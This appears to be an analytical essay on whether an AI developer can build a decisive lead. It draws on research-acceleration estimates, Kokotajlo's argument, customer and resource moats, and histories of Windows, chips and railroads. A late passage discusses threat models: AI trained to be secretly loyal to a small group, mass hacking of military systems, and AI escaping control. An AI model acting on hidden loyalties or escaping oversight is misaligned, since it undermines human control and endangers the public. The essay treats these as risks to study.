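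The result depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The tests also favor tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. To account for such problems, METR widened its range to between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

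Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up. It polled 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. The share of code submissions that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

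Yet in an interview that The News International covered on November 29, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. He gave no measurement to compare with the October report. Both statements could be true if the effect grew during the autumn, or if it already existed in October but was too small for the index to detect. The index did rise 30 percent faster after April, at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Google also has a commercial reason to present its models as good enough to improve themselves.

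These figures are stronger evidence of faster research than of a growing lead. METR estimates that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. A rival working at the old pace would have fallen another year behind, but OpenAI tied with Anthropic in September and Google took first place in October. They must have sped up too, learned from Anthropic, or benefited from its decision to hold back its best models.

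### Can a gradual takeoff still produce one winner?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI research speeds up over several years instead of a few days. Many people had concluded that this was impossible because other developers would have time to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

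Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If progress runs 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should be.

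The leader can get that far ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use every published innovation plus the ones it keeps secret. Suppose there are 1,000 published innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones and its closest rival has 80. The leader then has more to work with than any single rival, even though the others together may know far more. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the leader's secret stock grows faster than the rival's.

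Kokotajlo expected a lead to lengthen when a project kept its innovations secret and had funding from investors, a parent company or a government. Leaks, spies and products that others could easily copy would shorten it. He argued that making research 10 to 100 times faster would not make leaks that much more frequent, because leaks depend on people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

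Automating research removes one of the ways a leading developer's methods spread, because an AI researcher can't leave to work for a competitor. But a spy who steals the model gets a copy of the whole AI workforce, provided the spy's employer has enough chips to run it.

Rivals could also join forces and keep their published innovations from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard, because AI progress depended mostly on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition could itself gain a decisive advantage.

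Christiano replied that compute, energy, data and other software drive most AI progress. A project with more compute than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, so it would have to be something like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo answered that the leader needed only more compute than any single rival. Christiano found that unconvincing too, because if having the largest cluster mattered so much, investors should already be pooling their money in one much larger project, and their failure to do so would be an enormous market failure.

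The reply is strongest if AI transforms the economy before any project gets far ahead, because much of the world's spending would then go to compute. But a software explosion could come earlier, while AI chips were still a small part of the economy. One company might then hold most of the chips without being nearly as large as a state. No company was close to holding most of them at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute.

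### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead in secret innovations with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 more innovations than a rival that makes 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If research becomes ten times as fast, a rival missing the same 300 innovations would be less than four months behind.

Whether the leader keeps its lead in time depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. If every project keeps everything secret, they are like identical cars that start three seconds apart and accelerate along the same road. The distance between the cars grows, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90 percent of the leader's new innovations come from public research, most of what speeds up the leader also speeds up its rivals, and the lead in time shrinks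 sharply.

Faster progress does not by itself bring a decisive lead closer. At ten times the old speed, a three-year lead may be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be, but a fixed stock of secrets that once gave a three-year lead now gives one of less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

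Faster progress also shortens the time advantage that a compute lead gives. A developer with 1.5 times its rival's effective compute is an estimated two months ahead at the earlier pace of progress, but one month ahead if both companies progress twice as fast. The research feedback loop widens the gap only if the leader gains more from it than its rival does.

Kokotajlo still considered a decisive advantage possible if progress was concentrated in few enough hands. He thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to be doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. It is also unclear whether a lead should be measured in time. A military advantage may depend on what the leader can do that its rival can't, in which case a gap of 1,000 innovations may matter as much after four months as after ten years.

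Developers today keep more of their progress secret than Kokotajlo's comparison to the wind would suggest. Anthropic blacked out much of METR's evidence on what had caused Anthropic's speed-up. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others a roadmap for going faster. He presented the second reason as a matter of safety, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

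### Selling a model or keeping it

A developer with a much better model can sell it or use it only for its own research. Selling brings in money and some data about how the model fails. It also lets rivals train on the model's answers, gives them a better research assistant and takes up chips.

In 2019, Kokotajlo expected that a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He gave the example of DeepMind, which had never made a profit. Withholding a model now costs a developer much more in lost revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison relayed.

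Anthropic could still do without customers for a while. Its $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June would pay for about three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, though the bills will rise as suppliers deliver its orders. Serving customers takes at most a third of its compute. Moving all of that to research and other internal work would give those uses about 1.5 times as much compute as before, which is worth a lead of only about two months by the earlier estimate. The company would lose $17 billion of revenue a quarter.

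A developer has more reason to withhold a model that is a much better researcher, because each month of exclusive use helps it build the next model. But it can get some of this advantage and still keep its customers by only delaying the release. It can also sell access to a model and keep the training methods secret, much as Google sells advertising around its search results without publishing its ranking algorithm.

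One example of a delay is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The restriction kept most competitors from using the model or training on its answers, while Anthropic's own staff could work with it. Anthropic's stated reason was a leap in hacking ability, so the restriction is not evidence that the company wanted to keep a better research tool to itself.

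By a rough reading of a chart in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size used to take about six months. The head start lasted about two months, until Fable 5 came out in June.

Google also at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a group of cyber defenders while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google opened the model to the public later in October.

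Some delays are longer. One of the models behind Anthropic's measured acceleration finished training in July, and METR still described it as unreleased in November. Safety tests, a shortage of chips or the wish to keep an advantage could all explain such a delay, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is. The reason matters less for the race than for judging the company's motives, since rivals don't have the model either way.

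### Can a company outgrow its trading partners?

Even a developer with excellent AI has to buy chips, electricity and other companies' technology. To pay for them, it has to sell something or find investors. If it trades, its partners gain too, which limits how far it can pull ahead of the rest of the economy.

If the leader and the rest of the world split the gains from trade equally, the leader's share of total output can approach one half but never pass it. Suppose the leader produces 1 unit a year and everyone else produces 99. Trade between them adds 2 units, and each side gets one. The leader doubles in size, while the rest of the world grows by about 1 percent. If both produced 50 units, the same trade would make each grow by 2 percent.

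AI companies are still at the early stage, when a company can grow much faster than its trading partners. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. These rates are weak evidence of whether either company could keep growing that fast once it made up a large part of the economy.

A company that refused to trade would have trouble keeping up. In an economy growing quickly because of AI, investors who could afford the leading project this year might be relatively poor three years later, unless they also owned companies that sold the new technology. Kokotajlo accepted this objection. A project could have more innovations than anyone else and still fall behind because others could buy more chips.

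The limit depends on the developer and its customers splitting the gains from trade equally. A developer with a unique product might keep 80 percent of the gains, and its share of the economy could then rise toward 80 percent. This is currently difficult because customers can buy a similar model from a competitor. So a lead in ability could weaken the limit by removing the competition that keeps prices down.

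The software loop could also let a developer that already had enough chips improve its AI without help from a trading partner. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that this loop would slow down after about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. The developer would then need more or better chips, and would have to trade again unless its AI had by then made it strong enough to take what it needed.

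A decisive advantage doesn't have to come from economic size. Kokotajlo gave the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and income and ruled it within about three years. An AI that was good at hacking or weapons design might similarly give a small company power far out of proportion to its revenue.

A government could avoid the funding problem by taxing companies that trade and spending the proceeds on an AI project that kept all its discoveries secret. The project's budget would grow with the economy even if it never sold anything, and its researchers could still use everything that other developers published.

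## What does each explanation predict about a leading developer?

A lead built on customers and a lead built on chips can look the same for a year or two, because either gives a developer a good product and growing revenue. The difference appears when a rival releases a better model, a rich newcomer arrives or money runs short. The table compares a case in which only the customer feedback loop keeps the leader ahead with one in which only resources do.

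| | Customers keep the leader ahead | Resources keep the leader ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers survive? | One, if use keeps improving a shared product; more if learning levels off | As many as revenue and chip supply can support, probably a few |
| Does a better model displace the leader? | Only if it outweighs what the leader has learned from use | Yes, until the leader catches up by using more compute |
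| Can a rich company or state enter late? | It can build a model, but it must also win users | Yes, after a few years of building, if suppliers sell to it |
| Which layer of the industry holds the power? | The assistants and agents that people use | Chips, electricity and cloud computing |
| What do open-weight models do to the lead? | Little | They make it less profitable but don't end it |
| What pulls apart first? | Market share, then ability | Ability, then market share |

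### The reasoning behind the predictions

A customer feedback loop leaves only one company in the market if new customers keep improving the product and most people use just one such product; both conditions are necessary. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist despite Facebook's huge number of users, because a new network can offer something different. They also note that MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived. A market in which the leader's advantage comes from its customers may therefore support several companies, but a leader that starts losing users may decline quickly, since each departure gives the remaining users a reason to leave.

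If control of resources keeps a developer ahead, the number of developers depends on how revenue compares with development costs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives a simple test for whether a second project could enter the market for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do. If AGI brings in more than double what it costs to train, a second project can take half the revenue and still cover its training costs. This threshold is too low, because a second seller also pushes prices down. In the simple version of Sutton's model, each of two companies earns only a quarter of what customers spend, so spending has to be at least four times the development cost.

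In the summer of 2026, developers offered discounts of up to 75 percent. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes such a price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and earn monopoly profits. The bet makes more sense if a leader stays ahead because of its customers, since discounts then attract users whom a later entrant can't easily win over. If a leader stays ahead because of its resources, the survivors can charge high prices only until someone else raises enough money to compete.

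If use has improved the leader's product, a rival needs a model that is better by more than that improvement to win customers. If the leader's only advantage is its compute, customers should switch as soon as a rival has a better model and the chips to serve them. Programmers who buy models through OpenRouter have switched much like this. The blogger tmychow found in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that a model stayed among the five most used there for a median of only three weeks, though some of those models probably lost their place to a newer one from the same developer rather than to a rival's.

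For chatbots, tmychow expects customers to stay, just as people choose one web search engine and keep it. Only Yahoo and Google have ever dominated search. To draw customers away, a new chatbot would have to be so much better that people noticed on the first try, without looking at test scores.

If control of resources keeps the leader ahead, a latecomer needs chips and staff, which it can get with enough money. Fortune (2026) names SpaceX and the state investment funds of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi as possible challengers. The funds have cheap capital and plentiful power, and can work with both Western and Chinese companies. If customers keep the leader ahead, a latecomer also needs users, but it can attract them with subsidies. Giving 50 million people a subscription that normally costs $20 a month would mean forgoing $12 billion a year, not much more than the $8.5 billion that a gigawatt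 of servers costs. Many of those users would leave when the subsidy ended, unless data from their use had by then improved the product enough to keep them.

Money doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that could spend billions on a frontier model and judged that three of them, including Meta and xAI, had little to show for it. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Google, which in 2017 had the money, the data centers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of it. Know-how and good management are also resources, and they may be harder for a latecomer to buy than chips.

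A company has power when its customers have no good alternative. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) that people can easily replace a language model, but not an agent that knows their preferences and acts through their bank, calendar and email. A company that controlled such agents could charge shops unreasonable commissions. If control of resources matters more, the profits should go to the owners of chips and data centers. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) observes that infrastructure companies earn money whichever model wins, and the AI Now Institute expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain most in the long run because AI developers need more and more of their computing power.

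Prices can help to tell the explanations apart. In early 2026 the price of renting a chip rose, while the price of a given level of AI ability kept falling. That fits the resource explanation, though agents have not been on sale long enough for anyone to know what commissions they could charge.

An open-weight model as capable as Claude would still lack the information Claude has stored about its users and the lessons from their corrections. If a leader's advantage comes from its customers, such a model should therefore do it little harm, although it could help other companies build competing agents cheaply. If the advantage comes from compute, the leader stays ahead of open-weight models in capability, but competition from them limits what it can charge, so it can buy fewer chips unless investors make up the difference.

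Under the customer explanation, a developer gains users first, then improves its model by learning from them. Under the resource explanation, the better model comes first and customers follow, perhaps months later if contracts or a shortage of chips delay them. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use could get far ahead in ability without any change in its market share. The reinvestment loop makes this order harder to see, because revenue from new customers also pays for later models. But a developer could use new data in its next round of training, while new income takes a year or more to turn into compute.

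### Two leaders with 40 percent each

In a hypothetical market of 100 million customers, Company A and Company B have 40 million each. Each company's product has a base value of 90 points. A sells to consumers and learns from their use, which adds 10 points. B sells to businesses that keep their data out of training, but it has three times as much compute as A, which also adds 10 points. Both products are therefore worth 100 points.

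A smaller rival, with as much compute as A, now finds a better training method. If its model is worth 95 points, it beats A's underlying model in tests but not A's product, and A's customers stay. If the model is worth 103 points, both leaders start to lose customers.

Suppose that after a year half of each leader's customers have left, A's learning follows the curve with diminishing returns, with N at 20 million, and old data loses its relevance. A's 10 points then shrink to 7.3. The rival gains 7.3 points from the 20 million consumers it has won, so its lead over A grows from 3 points to 13. Its lead over B grows only to 10, because the value of B's product doesn't depend on how many people use it and is still 100.

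Both leaders can copy the method, but A has less time to do it. If A copies it at once, its product is worth 113 points and easily beats the rival's. If A takes a year, its product only matches the rival's at 110. B can wait a year and still reach 113 because it applies the method with three times the compute, provided it can pay for its chips after losing half its customers.

That condition matters more when funding collapses. Suppose both leaders keep all their customers and each earns $30 billion a year, but A spends $12 billion on compute and B spends $36 billion. If investors and lenders withdraw, A can carry on, while B is $6 billion short before it pays any staff. Cutting its compute bill to $30 billion would hardly hurt B's models, because it would still have 2.5 times as much compute as A and, by the earlier formula, would lose about one month of its lead.

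B is in real danger only if it can't cancel its contracts. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* imagines a future in which slower growth and compute commitments made during the boom force Anthropic to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. The technical lead could survive such a sale, but Anthropic would no longer be independent. Borrowing can also become expensive before funding runs out. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* cites economist Dean Baker's report that CoreWeave already has to pay 16 percent interest on long-term debt.

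A is safe in this example only because its customers pay. If most of them used a free version and A earned just $8 billion, it would be $4 billion short. Cutting off the free users would save money, but A would also lose much of the data that had put it ahead.

A loss of chips hurts A sooner than B, although A's lead did not come from chips. Suppose A has 1 million chips, B has 3 million and each needs 500,000 to serve its customers. If both lose two-thirds of their chips because suppliers cancel their contracts, A can serve only about 27 million of its 40 million customers. The other 13 million go elsewhere, and their use starts to improve a competitor's model. B can still serve everyone and has 500,000 chips left for research, down from 2.5 million. Its customers notice no change until the next generation of models, when B loses its 10-point advantage.

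### Windows and leading-edge chips

Desktop computers show how long customers can keep a company ahead. In the US antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Jackson (1999) found that the company had held more than 90 percent of the world market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible chips every year for a decade, and at least 95 percent in the last couple of those years. Its share was still well above 80 percent with Apple's computers included.

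In its later ruling, reprinted in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*, the court concluded that an "applications barrier to entry" would have kept rivals out even if Microsoft had charged far more than a competitive price for a long time. This barrier was the indirect network effect of the many programs written for Windows.

No AI developer has a network effect as strong as the one Windows had. Software companies had to rewrite a Windows program before it would run on a Mac, whereas a user can give the same request in plain English to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Most large companies use or test at least three families of AI models, while hardly anyone used three operating systems at once. The comparison with Windows would fit better if banks and shops built services that worked with only one developer's agent.

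Chip manufacturing shows how the need for capital and know-how can leave an industry with few leading companies. In the early 2000s, according to tmychow, 26 companies made 130-nanometer chips. By 2020, only three made 7-nanometer chips. TSMC is now alone at the frontier, according to tmychow, and has about 67 percent of the world market. An advanced factory cost about $31 million in today's money in the late 1960s and costs around $20 billion now.

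That chipmaking cost doubled about every six years on average. The cost of developing a leading AI model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every seven months. If rising costs were enough to drive companies out, AI should be consolidating about ten times as fast as chipmaking did. But by the OECD's count, the number of developers with leading models had grown after three years of rising costs, because investors kept supplying the money.

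Intel's history shows how slowly a lead of this kind can fade. After IBM chose Intel's processors for its first PC, Intel took 80 to 90 percent of the market within ten years. AMD reached 25 percent in the mid-2000s with better chips, then fell back and did not start to recover until the late 2010s. AMD's processors ran the same software as Intel's, so an applications barrier can't explain why AMD fell back. tmychow attributes Intel's lead to economies of scale, which let it spread research costs over more sales, and thinks Intel lost its dominance only because it stagnated for a decade.

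AI developers are less secure than TSMC or Intel because their methods spread in months, while much of the skill of making chips stays with experienced engineers. AI developers' equipment also loses its value sooner. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years. TSMC's dominance is easier for others to accept than an AI developer's might be, because TSMC makes chips for competing designers and doesn't compete with them by selling its own designs.

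### Gahntz's four futures

The two histories differ in how hard the product is to replace and how much money it takes to make. *Who Wins AI?* (2026), which Mozilla senior fellow Maximilian Gahntz wrote for European policymakers, uses the same two variables to describe four possible AI markets.

| Scenario | Can customers swap models? | Capital needed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
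| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | For general work, but not in specialist fields | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and big technology companies |

In the Generic AI scenario, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, they resemble oil, which is the same whoever sells it but expensive to extract. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify frontier developers' current stock market values, because they could earn oligopoly profits only in that scenario.

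Big AI is what the resource explanation predicts when taken to its conclusion. In Brent Crude AI, a resource advantage keeps newcomers out but doesn't put any one developer ahead, because several rich companies sell nearly the same thing. Customers matter most in Specialized Frontiers, where a company might learn from hospitals or factories that no rival can observe. But Gahntz's variables describe the market and don't identify its cause. If customers can't swap models, a regulator would need to know whether that is because one developer has learned more from its users or because it has more chips.

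In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow argues that similar outcomes depend on technical progress. If models stop improving, open models turn AI models into a commodity and the value goes to products. If progress slows and depends on new research ideas, each developer may find its own niche. If more compute keeps producing better models, only a few developers survive. A leading developer's future may depend less on its rivals than on whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth paying for.

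Gahntz concludes that chip and compute providers win in all four scenarios. That seems too strong for the Generic AI scenario, where the cost of training and running models falls sharply. If the compute needed for each task fell by 90 percent and people gave AI only twice as many tasks, demand for compute would fall by 80 percent. The providers would still have to pay for data centers they had built for a larger market.

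Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most possible futures, because nobody knows which one is coming. Governments could require products to work together, make it cheaper to change cloud providers, buy from alternative suppliers and attach conditions to public spending on AI. Lower cloud switching costs would weaken a lead based on resources, and rules that let agents work with any service would weaken a lead based on customers.

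### How a bust could make the largest companies larger

A financial crash would test the resource explanation, because it would suddenly change who could raise money. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

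Earlier busts ended this way. After the Panic of 1873, American railroads went through decades of bankruptcies and mergers, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Kshirsagar. After the telecom crash of the early 2000s, Level 3 bought the networks of several bankrupt competitors, and Verizon bought the former WorldCom. The AI boom may be larger than either. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on AI data centers from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63 percent of GDP a year, compared with 2.24 percent for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

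Kshirsagar argues that an AI bust could lead to even more concentration. Railroad track and optical fiber lasted for decades, so they stayed useful to whoever ended up owning them. A newcomer that took over a bankrupt data center full of two-year-old chips would struggle to compete with companies that had the latest ones. Kshirsagar thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough steady income to keep replacing their chips through a crash.

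But old chips can still be valuable. Anthropic pays a high price for Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, because it needs the capacity. The short life of chips also limits what a survivor gains. Three years after a crash, the survivors would need new hardware too, and a newcomer with new funding could buy the same generation. The newcomer would still lag in staff and methods, which a survivor could have acquired cheaply from failed competitors.

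A buyer of a bankrupt developer should most want its users and their data if customers keep a developer ahead, but its researchers, sites and chip contracts if resources do. A company that bought OpenAI or Anthropic would get all of these, so the takeover could create a stronger leader than either explanation predicts by itself.

*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that authorities should make cloud companies give up their stakes in AI developers before a crash, so that one failure doesn't bring down the others. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value would turn such gains into losses. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) likewise argues that antitrust cases brought after the damage is done are too slow for technology markets. However,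 cutting independent developers off from cloud companies' money could start the consolidation that Wheeler wants to prevent.

### Many users or unmatched ability

A developer that dominated through customers could influence what hundreds of millions of people read, buy and believe. Von Thun warns of manipulation and surveillance, and of agents that endanger financial stability by making the same purchases or investments at the same time. If 50 million voters in a country used one assistant and it persuaded 1 percent of them to switch from one party to another, the gap between the two parties would shift by a million votes. A faulty update could also do great damage by giving everyone the same bad advice.

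Such a developer does not need to have the best AI. Its competitors might have equally capable models and could use them to detect the manipulation, warn the public and offer an alternative. This protects users only if the warning reaches them. If most of them got their news through the same assistant, it could play down the evidence.

A developer that dominated through resources might have few customers but far stronger AI than its competitors. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes how a small group could use such a lead to seize power. The group could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to it, and a government or army might adopt them without noticing. Competitors with weaker models might also be unable to detect the hidden loyalties. The group could instead hack many military systems at once, or use superhuman strategy and persuasion. It would not need the large human workforce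 that seizing power used to require, or that workforce's consent.

These harms come from people who control AI, but the same difference applies to AI that escapes control. A widely used model with a hidden flaw would already have access to many accounts and businesses, though other developers' models might help contain it. A model far more capable than any other might do serious harm from inside one company, before it had any outside users.

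Governments can see market share from sales figures, but a lead in ability may exist only inside a company's data centers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Such an order can quickly reduce a developer's influence over its users. It does much less to reduce a resource lead, because a company that can't sell a model may still be able to use it for research. To limit that lead, a government would have to inspect internal models and large training runs.

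Hadshar expects the routes to power to reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence, and control over information makes both easier to keep. The most dangerous leader would therefore have both the users and AI that no rival has matched. The reinvestment loop could produce such a leader if customers' payments bought a lasting lead in compute.

### One project or several

If racing between developers is the main danger, one remedy is to leave only one developer. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). Forethought's research note examines a related plan for the United States and its allies to merge their AGI projects into one.

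A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. Forethought doubts the gain would be large. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

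Merging the American projects could ease or intensify the race with China. It would pool their compute, and a larger American lead would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous step. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, which is equivalent to a lead of about six months under the earlier formula. That is an upper estimate, because much of the compute would still have to serve customers. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also become slow and bureaucratic, and a government that had created it to beat China would struggle to justify a pause.

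A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Forethought thinks merging projects would do more to keep models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive. The government could also protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

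Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and without competitors it would have less reason to give the public access to its best AI. It would also be closer to the government, which would make a coup easier to prepare. Its founders could limit its powers and let many companies sell versions of its models, but these limits would depend on policy, and a project with enough power could ignore them. If there were several projects, each would have to keep selling good models to survive.

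Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. This is partly because it puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher, and that regulation can't slow the race, could reasonably accept more concentrated power to gain time.

Events since 2024 give mixed evidence on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for binding limits on November 30, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Amodei suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Developers had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, objected that large companies can absorb the fixed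 costs of Amodei's plan while small ones can't. If he is right, rules meant to make several projects safe could also reduce their number.

Forethought also rejects the argument that a merger is bound to happen. Rising costs may reduce the number of projects to a few but not to one, and the government can work through contracts instead of ownership. Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best, and a rule on sharing models to keep a project that automates its research from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The rule would require the leader to sell competitors the weights, or trained parameters, of any model that took a tenth as much effective compute as its best one.

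By the earlier formula, a tenfold gap in effective compute equals a lead of about 11 months, or under six if progress is twice as fast. The rule would therefore let competitors start less than a year behind, however much the leader had spent. They would still need chips to run and improve the model. The rule also wouldn't give them the leader's customers, so it would reduce a lead in ability far more than a lead in market share.
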